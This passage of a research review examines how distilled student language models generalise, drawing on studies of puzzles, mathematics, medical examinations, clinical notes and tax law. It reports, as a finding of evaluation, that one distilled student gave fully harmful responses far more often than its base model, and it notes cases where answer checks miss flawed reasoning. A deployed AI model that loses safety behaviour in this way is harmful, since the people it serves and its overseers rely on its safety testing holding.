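The researchers trained one model only on F1 followed by F2, then asked it to apply F1 twice to HUSP. F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so applying it twice gives HUSP again. The model's first step was correct and gave UHFC. It then wrote F2 instead of F1 as the remaining operation, moved the U to the end and answered HFCU.

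The model carried out both operations correctly, so a reader who checked each line against the one before would find no error. The reader would have to go back to the question to see the mistake. A lawyer could miss the same kind of mistake if a student model applied the usual second step of an English-law analysis to a Scots contract and carried it out without error.

The model had no reason to behave differently, because F2 came second in every training example and a model that ignored the second instruction would still fit the data perfectly. A fairer test used models trained on three of the four possible pairs, leaving out F2 followed by F2. The intermediate strings were all correct, but only 0.01% of the answers were. Even here, a model could fit the data while ignoring the second instruction whenever F2 came first, because F1 always came next. The few correct answers were probably luck,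 since applying F2 and then F1 to strings like ANAN gives the same result as applying F2 twice. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 have this pattern, or about 0.006%.

Models trained on F1 then F2 and tested on F2 then F1 got every answer right and every trace wrong. They applied the operations in the order they had learned, but the order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer. Checking only the answers would have missed the error. When the researchers paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that order did matter, the models scored zero on traces and answers.

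Changes in length also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of three or five letters, and one of them answered a five-letter problem with four letters. However, a further round of training could fill such gaps with little new data. The models quickly learned a new pair when it made up about 0.015% of the data in that round, but this only helps a developer who knows which pair is missing.

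### Does this apply to pretrained models?

These models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained on no English, so they may be a poor guide to a student whose base model was trained on a large part of the internet. Zhao and colleagues partly answered this objection by fine-tuning two ordinary pretrained models on the language used to train the earlier ones. The table gives the share of problems in which the whole trace and the answer were correct.

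| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs from the training data | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of practised operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32% | 10% |

Pretraining did not protect these models from the effects of narrow fine-tuning, but the results may not apply to reasoning in general. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples of one artificial task, and the models had not learned any meaning for the operation names beforehand. DeepSeek's students were trained on 800,000 samples of far more varied work. Also, neither model in the table learned from a teacher's reasoning. The experiment is most relevant to an organisation that fine-tunes a student on its own templates, such as a bank with thousands of examples of one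 loan form.

The paper also proves an upper bound on error similar to Ben-David's. When no test problem could have appeared in training, the bound is 200%, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The theorem is consistent with the failures but does not predict them, so the paper's argument depends on its experiments.

### When the teacher's reasoning is too long

Several other experiments did use distillation and varied the traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One copy of each student learned from the long traces of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and another from the short solutions of an ordinary model of the same size. The scores below are the Qwen2.5 students' averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

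| Student size | After long traces | After short solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Students from the Llama family also switched somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest students did better with a weaker teacher. The 0.5B student scored 20.4% after learning from a 3B model and 16.9% after learning from a 72B model. The 3B student did best with a mixture of one long trace for every four short ones, scoring 45.9%.

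Some of these differences are too small to interpret. A single AIME question changes the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between long and short traces for the 3B Llama student. The pattern across ten students is stronger evidence.

Knowledge may matter as much as size. A 1.5B student specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general one, and Li and colleagues suspect that small students struggle with long traces because they lack background knowledge. If so, a small general model may learn less from a teacher's reasoning about drug interactions than a small mathematics model learns from a teacher's reasoning about algebra. The 3B threshold is not fixed. DeepSeek's 1.5B student did well on AIME after training on long traces, but it started from a mathematics model and had about a hundred times as many samples as Li and colleagues' students.

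### Correct answers that teach false confidence

A trace can also suit a student poorly because its writer had information that the student won't have. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, showed this by using the 7B R1 student as its own teacher, which is called self-distillation. On a set of fairly hard problems, the model's ordinary responses averaged 13,054 tokens and contained an average of 182 words that signal hesitation, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". When the prompt included a correct solution, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 9 such words. Relative to response length, hesitation words fell by about two thirds, from 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

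The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct ordinary responses and another on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. A filter that checks final answers would have accepted every example in both training sets.

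The second copy had learned to write its reasoning as if the answer were already known. If a student's reasoning never expresses doubt about a step, the student doesn't go back to correct it, so one error can carry through the rest of the trace. But the two training sets also differed about sixfold in length, so hesitation may not fully explain the difference between the copies.

Other experiments suggest that length and hesitation both matter. When Guha and colleagues removed the self-reflection from 12,000 traces, the average length fell from 11,593 tokens to 328, and the average score of the student trained on them fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Training only on traces of up to 2,048 tokens, with their self-reflection intact, gave 34.2%, but this also left fewer examples. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning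 the 7B R1 student on 800 of its own traces written without expressions of uncertainty. The student's AIME 2024 score fell from 15 problems to 9 (50% to 30%). Three ordinary base models lost two to four problems each, but they had solved only four or five to begin with, so chance could account for much of their decline.

The habit of reconsidering probably matters more than the words that signal it. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, blocked a distilled 32B student from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Its scores dropped but stayed comparable, and it still went back over its steps in other ways.

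Developers have a commercial reason to shorten traces, since every token takes time and costs money, and their own tests may not reveal the harm. Kim and colleagues also tried an on-policy version, in which a copy of the model that can see the solution scores the student's attempts. This kind of training had made answers to chemistry questions shorter and better, but on varied mathematics problems it made them shorter and worse. One Qwen3 8B student reached about the same training score as a model trained by reinforcement learning, while its AIME score kept falling. The paper attributes the difference to how many kinds of task the training covers. With few kinds, a student doesn't need to hesitate in its reasoning because it rarely meets anything new. A concise student might therefore do well on a clinic's repetitive cases but poorly on an unusual patient.

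### Same puzzle, different numbers

The puzzles in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) are easy for most adults. In the original, Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. Only the numbers differ between versions, so anyone who can solve one can solve them all.

Guha and colleagues gave distilled students six versions of a similar puzzle about friends, with 100 attempts at each. OpenThinker-32B, a student of R1, was right almost every time on two versions and almost never on another. Smaller students did worse overall. Accuracy varied much less across versions for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, which were leading reasoning models at their release.

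Imitating a teacher can't be the only cause of the large swings, because QwQ-32B also had them and its training included reinforcement learning. Distillation raised the students' average performance but didn't make them steady. The distilled 32B students did much better on average than ordinary models many times their size, including Llama 3.1 405B.

The average can therefore be misleading about risk. A student can score 83% by always solving five versions of a question and always failing the sixth, which has different numbers, rather than by having a one-in-six chance of error on each version. A hundred correct answers to one version would not show whether the student can solve the next. A bank that checks a debt-limit question with a single set of figures therefore learns only how the student performs on those figures.

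### Does a student find the same things hard?

A doctor who supervises a student model will tend to check difficult cases more carefully. That works only if the same cases are difficult for both the doctor and the model. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this overlap in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*.

The study tested R1, its six distilled students and six ordinary models from the same families on arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems. For each model, the researchers correlated the length of its reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The average was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary models.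 The paper argues that they had picked up R1's wordiness but not its ability to adjust the length of its reasoning to the problem.

The students were still more accurate than the ordinary models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. Most of that gain came from formal problems. Average accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4% on syllogisms, but only from 64.8% to 67.1% on everyday judgements about causes, where three of the six students scored slightly lower than the ordinary models.

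The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the paper treats the ordinary models as the students' base models, but the researchers used versions with extra training in following instructions. The 7B student, for example, started from a version without that training. The study therefore doesn't quite show that distillation made any particular model less like people. Second, the researchers had every model always choose its most likely token. DeepSeek advises against this setting because it can make the students repeat themselves endlessly, which would distort any measure of length.

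Trace length is also related to correctness in these students. Guha and colleagues found that the 7B R1 student's wrong answers on AIME averaged 18,198 tokens and its right ones 7,817. The difference was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, where wrong answers averaged 6,622 tokens and right ones 5,034. An unusually long trace may be a useful warning of error in competition mathematics but a weak one elsewhere.

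The evidence is clearer that a student can lose something its base model had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a fully harmful response to 14.5% of the requests in a safety test. OpenThinker3-7B, which Guha and colleagues trained from that model on 1.2 million reasoning samples, did so for 55.5%. Its training data contained no examples aimed at safety. Even if the base model passed a safety test, a buyer should run the test again on the student.

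### Problems the base model could not solve

None of this means that students learn only a style. A style would not help a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach, and distillation seems to do that. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, then over 128 independent attempts its chance of at least one success is

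$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%.$$

A problem that the model still misses after hundreds of attempts is very likely beyond it.

By this measure, the reinforcement learning tested taught models little new. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts their base models overtook them. But the 7B R1 student stayed well above its base model however many attempts both had, so it must have learned ways of solving problems that the base model almost never found.

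Fine-tuning on very little data can have a large effect. Hu, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B base model on one R1 solution to each of 920 old AIME problems, including the roughly 15% of solutions with wrong answers. The fine-tuned model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.6% for the best of three models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. Its score on graduate-level science questions also rose, from 34.9% to 60.0%, although all the training problems were mathematics.

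A student can outperform its teacher on a task it was trained to do. Guha and colleagues had R1 label US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, and kept the traces that agreed with the majority label. A 7B student trained on these traces, without expert labels, reached 81.9%, against 73.9% for R1. Its base model scored 27.1%, which is worse than guessing among three labels, so part of the gain probably came from learning how to answer. The training and test opinions came from the same collection, so the result shows what a student can do on familiar work.

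Pass@k is the wrong measure for assurance because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A mathematician can check 128 attempts and discard the 127 that failed, but a clinic usually takes one answer and has no quick way to check it. The result shows that distillation can extend what a student can do, but not that it makes the student dependable.

### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

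Distillation from written traces is a form of supervised training, which is often said to memorise while reinforcement learning generalises. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave supervised training too little data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem produced a much lower average than reinforcement learning.

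But reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, both right and wrong. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised training eight attempts per problem too, it generalised about as well as reinforcement learning. This training set had about 138,000 attempts, of which about 98,000 ended in a wrong answer. The best mixture of training text did better than reinforcement learning. It took 90% of its text from a copy of the same model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3 14B.

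That result is more a finding about data than a recommendation to skip reinforcement learning, since a model trained that way produced most of the best data. It also does not justify keeping wrong answers in medical training data. A failed solution in mathematics can contain many sound steps, but a medical trace with a wrong dose may teach the student that dose.

Part of the original gap may have had little to do with reasoning. After training on one solution per problem from Qwen3 14B, the student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. The student was probably answering in a form that the marking program couldn't read. This is still a failure to extrapolate to a new format, but an organisation could fix it much more cheaply than an inability to work out the answer.

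Hou and colleagues had another model label the method in each solution to see what the larger datasets added. It identified 138 methods, most of them rare. The larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and students trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on other tasks and solved more questions with them. This is a correlation based on a model's labels, but later work tested the idea more directly.

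*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) kept the number of training solutions fixed and varied how many teachers wrote them. After reinforcement learning, a 4B student trained on solutions from twelve teachers solved about 18 percentage points more of a set of held-out puzzles within 64 attempts than one trained on solutions from a single teacher. Seeing more kinds of puzzle helped this student less than seeing more ways to solve them, since going from 16 kinds of training puzzle to 399 added at most 6.4 points.

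The number of teachers seems to matter mainly because different teachers solve problems differently. Zhang and colleagues also drew two equally large training sets from one pool, one with varied approaches to solving problems and one with similar approaches. After identical reinforcement learning, the student trained on varied approaches solved 1,133 questions that the other student missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. Varied approaches still helped when a single model had written every solution, raising mathematics scores by 3 to 6 points.

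The narrow set was chosen to be narrow, which exaggerates the contrast with ordinary data, although the selection method also beat random selection. A larger uncertainty is that every student in the experiments went through reinforcement learning before the main tests. The R1 students and many community models didn't, so they could benefit less.

### What would reconcile the results

Differences in the range of methods covered by the training data explain much of the conflict. After training on about 3 million letter-puzzle examples, Qwen3 14B could not handle a new pair of operations, while training on 920 competition problems improved a 32B model's answers in science. The letter puzzles always allowed a shortcut, such as doing F1 after F2 without using the question. When the training data contains many methods, a fixed sequence stops working, and the student has to use the question to choose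 the next step. On this reading, a training set's value depends on which shortcuts it rules out, which its size does not reliably indicate.

This would also explain an apparent contradiction over diversity. Guha and colleagues found that students trained on questions from the best one or two sources did better than students trained on questions from eight or sixteen, while Zhang and colleagues found that variety helped. Guha's result is about where the questions come from, and the wider selection included weaker sources, whereas Zhang's is about how the solutions work. A developer can apply both findings by choosing good questions and collecting several different solutions to each.

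Students also do better when their training data covers the field they are tested on. Guha and colleagues trained one student on each of two sets of programming problems, and the students scored 47.3% and 36.7% on graduate-level science questions. When the researchers added science problems to each set, both students scored 52.7%. Reasoning learned from programming carried over to science, but the choice of programming problems made no difference to the score once the training data included science. If medicine is similar, mathematical traces can partly replace clinical ones, but clinical traces are still worth including.

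The best source of traces depends on the student. Small students learned more from short solutions and weaker teachers, and Hou and colleagues' student learned most from a better-trained copy of itself. In one of Guha and colleagues' comparisons, checking answers lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32B student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. Traces close to the student's own text can still do harm. The 7B R1 student itself wrote the traces that sharply lowered its AIME score, and it could see the solution when it wrote them. A developer therefore needs to know which model wrote the traces and what information it was given.

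A distilled student's performance also depends on how new problems differ from its training data. Distilled students improved on new problems in mathematics and science, but the same kind of student could fail a familiar puzzle when only the numbers changed, and a single model can show both results. None of these experiments tested facts or rules newer than the training data, and a wider range of methods would not supply them.

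A more decisive experiment would train students of several sizes on the same clinical or legal problems, varying only who wrote the traces and how many methods they contained. It would then score the students separately on new combinations, longer cases, changed formats and altered numbers, and mark their reasoning as well as their answers. None of these studies did all of that, so a developer's claim that a student "generalises" means little unless the developer says which of those changes the student can handle.

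## Tests on unfamiliar cases in medicine

Medical researchers have tested distilled students on several of these changes, but nearly all of their tests start from examination questions. Scores on the ordinary versions of those questions are therefore the baseline for the other results.

### The same cancer question, three times

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models for performance and cost efficiency*, tested R1 and its six distilled models three times each on 1,206 multiple-choice questions about cancer. They used keywords such as "sarcoma" to select the questions from MedQA, a public collection of medical licensing questions. In the table, consistency is the share of questions on which a model chose the same answer in all three runs.

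| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B student | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| 7B student | 38.5% | 24.6% |
| 8B student | 41.0% | 56.0% |
| 14B student | 83.5% | 72.4% |
| 32B student | 88.7% | 81.4% |
| 70B student | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| R1 | 91.4% | 90.5% |

The smallest student was more or less guessing. With four options, random guesses are right 25% of the time, and three such guesses at the same question all match about 6% of the time. The 70B student did worse than the 32B student on both measures, so a buyer can't simply pick the largest student.

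The 32B student scored 2.7 points below R1 on accuracy and 9 points below it on consistency. The consistency gap matters more to a clinic, because staff normally ask once and act on the answer. Wei and colleagues marked 1,070 questions as correct for the 32B student, but it gave the same answer in all three runs on only about 982. It therefore gave a wrong answer in at least one run on at least 88 of the questions marked correct. For R1, the same subtraction gives at least 11 such questions.

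An inconsistent error is also harder to manage than a consistent one. If a hospital finds a consistent error, it can warn its doctors. A student model that is wrong in one run out of three could give two patients with the same tumour different advice.

Fixing the random seed would make the student give the same answer each time, but that answer could still be wrong. The 8B student gave the same wrong answer three times on at least 181 questions. A clinic could instead ask each question three times and refer it to a doctor if the answers differ. With the 32B student, it would have referred 224 questions, nearly one in five.

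The accuracy gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. R1 was right on 62 questions that the 32B student got wrong, and the reverse happened on 30. Wei and colleagues report that R1 was also significantly better on diagnosis and treatment questions, but the table behind that claim can't be right, because it lists 165 errors by R1 on 829 of the questions, while R1 made only 104 errors on all 1,206.

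MedQA has been public for years, so the models' training data may include some of its questions. The scores also measure only the answers, which can improve while the written steps get worse, as *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found in a distilled medical model.

### The file on the laptop

Wei and colleagues accessed the students through online hosting services. A small clinic is more likely to run a compressed copy on its own computer. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with the 8B student on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the student was too big to fit in that memory, so the study used a version quantized to 4 bits.

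A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. The compression program divides the parameters into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of the 16 levels its scale allows. If the levels in a block run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The format used on the laptop keeps some of the more sensitive parameters at higher precision.

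Each rounding error is tiny, but together they shift the probability of every token. When two tokens, such as "benign" and "malignant", are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one the model writes and therefore the rest of its reasoning.

The paper's title refers to complex diagnostics, but the test was the first 1,000 questions of MedQA. The 8B student scored 55.0%, compared with 89.5% for R1 and 78.2% for o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model set to its highest effort. Local use did return valid answers more reliably, with the laptop failing at the first attempt on 0.2% of questions, against 4.6% for R1 over the internet.

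These figures don't show how much quantization harmed the student's performance, because He and colleagues tested no uncompressed copy and R1 is more than 80 times larger than the student. In the cancer study, the same 8B student scored 14 points lower, at 41.0%, although the paper reports no 4-bit compression. Compression is unlikely to have improved the score that much, but the two studies also used different questions, prompts and marking. In the laptop study, two reviewers read any answer that the marking program couldn't. Wei and colleagues had no budget for manual review, so some of their low scores for small students may be due to answers in an unexpected form.

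A hospital can learn rather little about the copy on its own machine from a published score for "the 8B student". Ollama, the program on the laptop, distributed the file as "DeepSeek-R1:8b", a name that doesn't show that the model was distilled or compressed. The hospital has to test the exact file, with the same prompt, settings and software that its staff will use. It should also keep the file's checksum, a short code computed from the contents, so that it can confirm later that nobody has swapped or updated the file.

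He and colleagues also tested the models with a search program that added passages from 18 medical textbooks to each question. The student's score rose only slightly, from 55.0% to 56.8%, and R1's fell to 85.6%. In a check on 50 questions, the search had found most of the relevant passages. The search setup was basic, and better-built systems have helped other models, but the result suggests that adding relevant passages may not make up for a student's missing knowledge.

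### Looking up a code

Hospitals record diagnoses, procedures and drugs as standard codes. In one list of procedures, 57.95 means replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested models on MedConceptsQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about what such codes mean. They compared four versions of the same 32B model, including R1's 32B student, taking the most common answer from three runs.

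| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Answer only | With free explanation | Told to work down the code hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 22.1% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| R1's student | 37.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Tuned to follow instructions | 37.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning model | 48.2% | 51.3% | 50.5% |

R1 itself scored 77.8% when it gave only the answer. The student scored 2.7 points below its teacher on cancer questions and 40 points below it on codes.

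Much of that gap probably reflects how many codes a model of this size has stored, since even the best 32B version got barely half of them right. But the student also failed to use some of what it had stored, since its score rose by 7 points when the prompt told it to recall the chapter, then the section, then the exact procedure. The instruction-tuned version, which never trained on R1's traces, beat it by almost 10 points when both could explain their answers. The four versions differ in more than one part of their training, so this isn't clean evidence that distillation lowered the student's score. It does show that the student learned to write like R1 without gaining R1's ability to recall codes.

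Zhang and colleagues then read 40 of the student's wrong answers. R1 typically rebuilds the path to a code one level at a time, for example from 81 to 81.3 to 81.36. The student often stopped after the first level or skipped the path altogether. In 80% of the wrong answers, it wrote words such as "wait", as if correcting itself, but kept its first guess and judged the other options by how well they matched it. In the remaining 20%, it moved between several answers before settling on one.

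Forty answers is a small sample. The researchers also chose only wrong answers, so the 80% doesn't show how often the student sticks to a first guess that is right. A hospital can avoid errors in codes by using a database, but sticking to a first guess is a more general problem because a student could do the same with a diagnosis.

### Recall, reasoning and a planted mistake

Medical examinations mix questions of fact with questions that require several steps of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate the two types and applied it to 11 common medical test sets. It labelled only 32.8% of the questions as mainly reasoning. It counted questions such as "What test confirms rabies from a corneal scraping?" as recall. A question about a mechanic who arrives pale, sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils, after repairing a plough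 tractor requires reasoning, because the reader has to infer pesticide poisoning before choosing the treatment.

The labels are rough. The classifier agreed with the medical annotators on 81% of a test sample. A rule that only counted words agreed with them on 72%, because reasoning questions tend to be longer. Still, the split shows that about two thirds of a typical overall score comes from remembering facts.

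Thapa and colleagues trained several student models from Llama-3.1-8B. The best was trained on m23k, a set of about 23,000 medical traces generated by R1.

| Model | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before distillation | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| The same, prompted to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% |
| Trained on the m23k answers without traces | 52.5% | 38.3% |
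| Trained on the m23k answers with traces | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |

The student clearly learned something from R1's medical traces, since training on the same questions with only the answers helped much less. Training on the traces raised its recall score by 8 points and its reasoning score by about 9. But a simple prompt gave the untrained model most of the recall gain, and only about 40% of the reasoning gain.

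Every model in the table does worse on reasoning questions than on recall questions, but the reasoning questions may also be harder in other ways. The gap between student and teacher is therefore a better sign of trouble, and it is 15 points on recall and 17 on reasoning. On this evidence, a student's reasoning is only slightly weaker than its recall, and both are well short of R1's. The source of the traces also mattered. A student trained on MedReason, a set of traces written with the help of GPT-4o, did slightly worse on both kinds of question than it did without that training.

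Thapa and colleagues also tested whether a student model can abandon a bad first guess. Failing to do so was the weakness in the code lookups. They wrote the first sentence of the model's answer, which named a wrong option, expressed uncertainty and stated an intention to think more. The model had to continue from there.

R1's overall accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%, the m23k student's from 56.1% to 45.3%, and the MedReason student's from 50.4% to 24.4%. The MedReason student copied the planted answer in 86% of its errors, and the m23k student did so in 68%. Llama fell from 44.4% to 29.3% before any medical training, so distillation isn't the cause of this weakness. Training on the m23k traces reduced it, and training on the MedReason traces made it worse.

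This test puts the mistake in the model's own words. A mistaken suspicion in a referral letter may influence the model less, although nobody measured that here. The remedy took little work. When Thapa and colleagues inserted false starts into a quarter of the m23k training traces, each followed by the correct reasoning, the Llama student lost only 4.9% of its accuracy in the test instead of 19.3%. Training on how to recover from mistakes had also helped student models in mathematics.

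### When the right option is missing

Doctors don't have a list of four possible answers to choose from when they see a patient. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested current models on 2,576 examination questions, first with the answer options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Larger models led smaller models from the same company by 10.1 percentage points with options and 13.4 without. The paper doesn't identify any of the small models as distilled, but a hospital would compare a distilled model with them, and multiple-choice scores understated how far the small models trailed the large ones.

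Some of the fall may be due to the wording of the questions, since one that asks "which of the following" can be hard to answer without its options. To address this, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, had a model rewrite questions to make sense without options and drop those that couldn't be converted. They then trained three students from the same 7B model on traces from a larger Qwen3 model, each with a different form of answer.

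| Answers in training | Tested on multiple choice | Tested on short answers | Tested on ranked lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Short answers | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| Ranked lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

The student trained on multiple-choice questions also did well on short-answer questions. The one trained on ranked lists kept writing lists whatever format the prompt specified, so the marking program couldn't extract an answer. The student presumably retained much of its medical knowledge. A developer could reasonably want a medical model to rank possible diagnoses, and so could easily train a student this way and then see it fail in software that expects one answer.

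High scores in a new format can mislead too. The multiple-choice student scored 57.7% because the right answer was somewhere in its lists, but the lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats, and no doctor would read a list that long.

General students can be fragile in the same way. OpenThinker3-7B, the student that became less safe after distillation, scored 27.6% on the multiple-choice questions, but only 3.8% when prompted to reason step by step and give its answer in a set format. A drop that large probably has more to do with the format of the answers than with their content.

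Distilled models can also keep multiple-choice habits when a question has no options. On the open questions in *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical examination questions, DeepSeek's distilled students often invented options in their reasoning and chose among them. This may be a reasonable method, since doctors also list possible diagnoses, but it fails if the list omits the right answer. Reasoning models in general lost some of their advantage on the open questions. They scored about 2 points lower on reasoning than on understanding when they had options and, according to *MediQAl*, 7.3 points lower when they didn't.

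Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a harder version of the same problem. They replaced the right answer in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. This is a perturbation test because it changes a known question in a controlled way and the right response to the change is known.

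When the familiar answer was removed from the options, R1's correct answers fell from 63 to 57, while those of Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 55 to 29. Llama mostly chose a wrong answer instead of rejecting all the options.

Bedi and colleagues tested R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the teacher and base model of DeepSeek's 70B student, but not the student itself. Nobody seems to have published this test for any distilled student. The 70B student's score could be close to R1's 84% or to Llama's 43%. A hospital would want to know which, and could find out with about a hundred questions and some of a clinician's time. Some of the questions should have "none" as a wrong answer. That option was always right in the original test, so a model that simply avoids it would look worse at medicine than it is.

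### R1 on real admission notes

Testing models on real notes changes the format, the level of detail and often the number of diseases at once. For *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected inpatient records from ten Chinese hospitals, removed the diagnosis from each admission note and asked R1 and six other models to supply it. Specialists in each field marked the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

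R1 earned full marks on 30 of 47 notes (64%), which tied for the best result. By comparison, it scored about 90% on MedQA questions in the cancer and laptop studies. The records were private and dated from January 2025, so the models are unlikely to have seen them before.

Most of the lost marks were for answers that were partly right. No model was completely wrong on more than three notes. Across all seven models, about half of the partly right answers left out a condition, such as the high blood pressure of a patient with acute heart failure. Another third claimed more than the evidence supported, for example by calling a benign ovarian tumour a teratoma. A multiple-choice question about a single diagnosis can't reveal either mistake.

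On separate questions about discharge summaries, R1 correctly extracted 97.7% of the facts and answered 85% of the questions that needed inference, so reading the notes was not the main difficulty.

Because the test used only 47 notes, R1's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%. Yang and colleagues also made the task easier than ward work by leaving out cases that depended on raw images or on laboratory results not yet available, as well as three notes with ambiguous information. R1 did far worse on the harder material in *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios*, which covers a type of scan common in cancer care. It diagnosed 10% of the difficult cases correctly and got 30% entirely wrong, though doctors often misdiagnose those cases too.

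Yang and colleagues tested no distilled student, although more than 820 Chinese hospitals had installed some DeepSeek model by May 2025. A student could beat R1's 64% if it had practised the task, as one student beat its teacher on Supreme Court opinions. But DeepSeek reports no training on admission notes, and its best student scored lower than R1 on both the cancer questions and the codes. A hospital planning to use the 32B student should expect it to do worse than R1 on such notes unless a test on the hospital's own records shows otherwise.

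That test would need many more unusual patients than the ten-hospital sample, in which only three of the 50 records involved a rare disease, too few to score separately. None of these medical studies gives a distilled student's score on rare diseases or on guidelines that changed after its training.

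## Tests on altered cases in law and finance

In tax law and much of finance, a program can work out the right answers to altered test questions. A researcher can raise a tax threshold or change a figure in a company's accounts, then rerun the calculation to get the new answer. The altered question and its answer are very unlikely to be in any model's training data. In medicine, doctors have to work out the right answer to every question again when a test changes a guideline.

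### A moved threshold

Suppose that a statute taxes income at 10% up to $20,000 and at 30% above that. Someone who earns $50,000 owes, in dollars,

$$0.10 \times 20{,}000 + 0.30 \times 30{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

A tester raises the threshold to $24,000 and gives the model the full text of the new statute. The tax is now

$$0.10 \times 24{,}000 + 0.30 \times 26{,}000 = 10{,}200.$$

If the model still answers $11,000, it has probably used the old threshold. If it answers $11,400, it has used the new threshold for the lower band and the old one for the upper band, taxing the same $4,000 twice. A multiplication error would usually give a different number, so the wrong answer helps identify the mistake.

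The tester also has to choose a taxpayer who owes a different amount under the new threshold. Someone who earns $15,000 owes $1,500 under both versions, so a model could use the old threshold and still give the right answer.

A test like this changes the figures in a rule but not its structure. A model could pass by putting the new figures into a familiar method and still fail on a new kind of tax relief. But the test does cover a common kind of legal change.

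### Tax law with the numbers changed

SARA, a set of test questions on US tax law, is well suited to this kind of alteration. It has 276 yes-or-no questions about whether a statement follows from the statutes and the facts of a case, and 100 about the amount of tax owed. People have also written the statutes and cases in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules.

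In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) built SARA+, an altered version of SARA. They changed numbers and dates in the statutes, in both English and Prolog, and changed the figures in the cases by up to 30%. They then ran the Prolog to get the new answers.

Twelve large models answered the questions directly, with the statutes in the prompt. They also translated the facts of each case into Prolog, and a solver, a program that carries out logical deductions, applied the human-written rules to those facts. The averages below are over the twelve models' scores.

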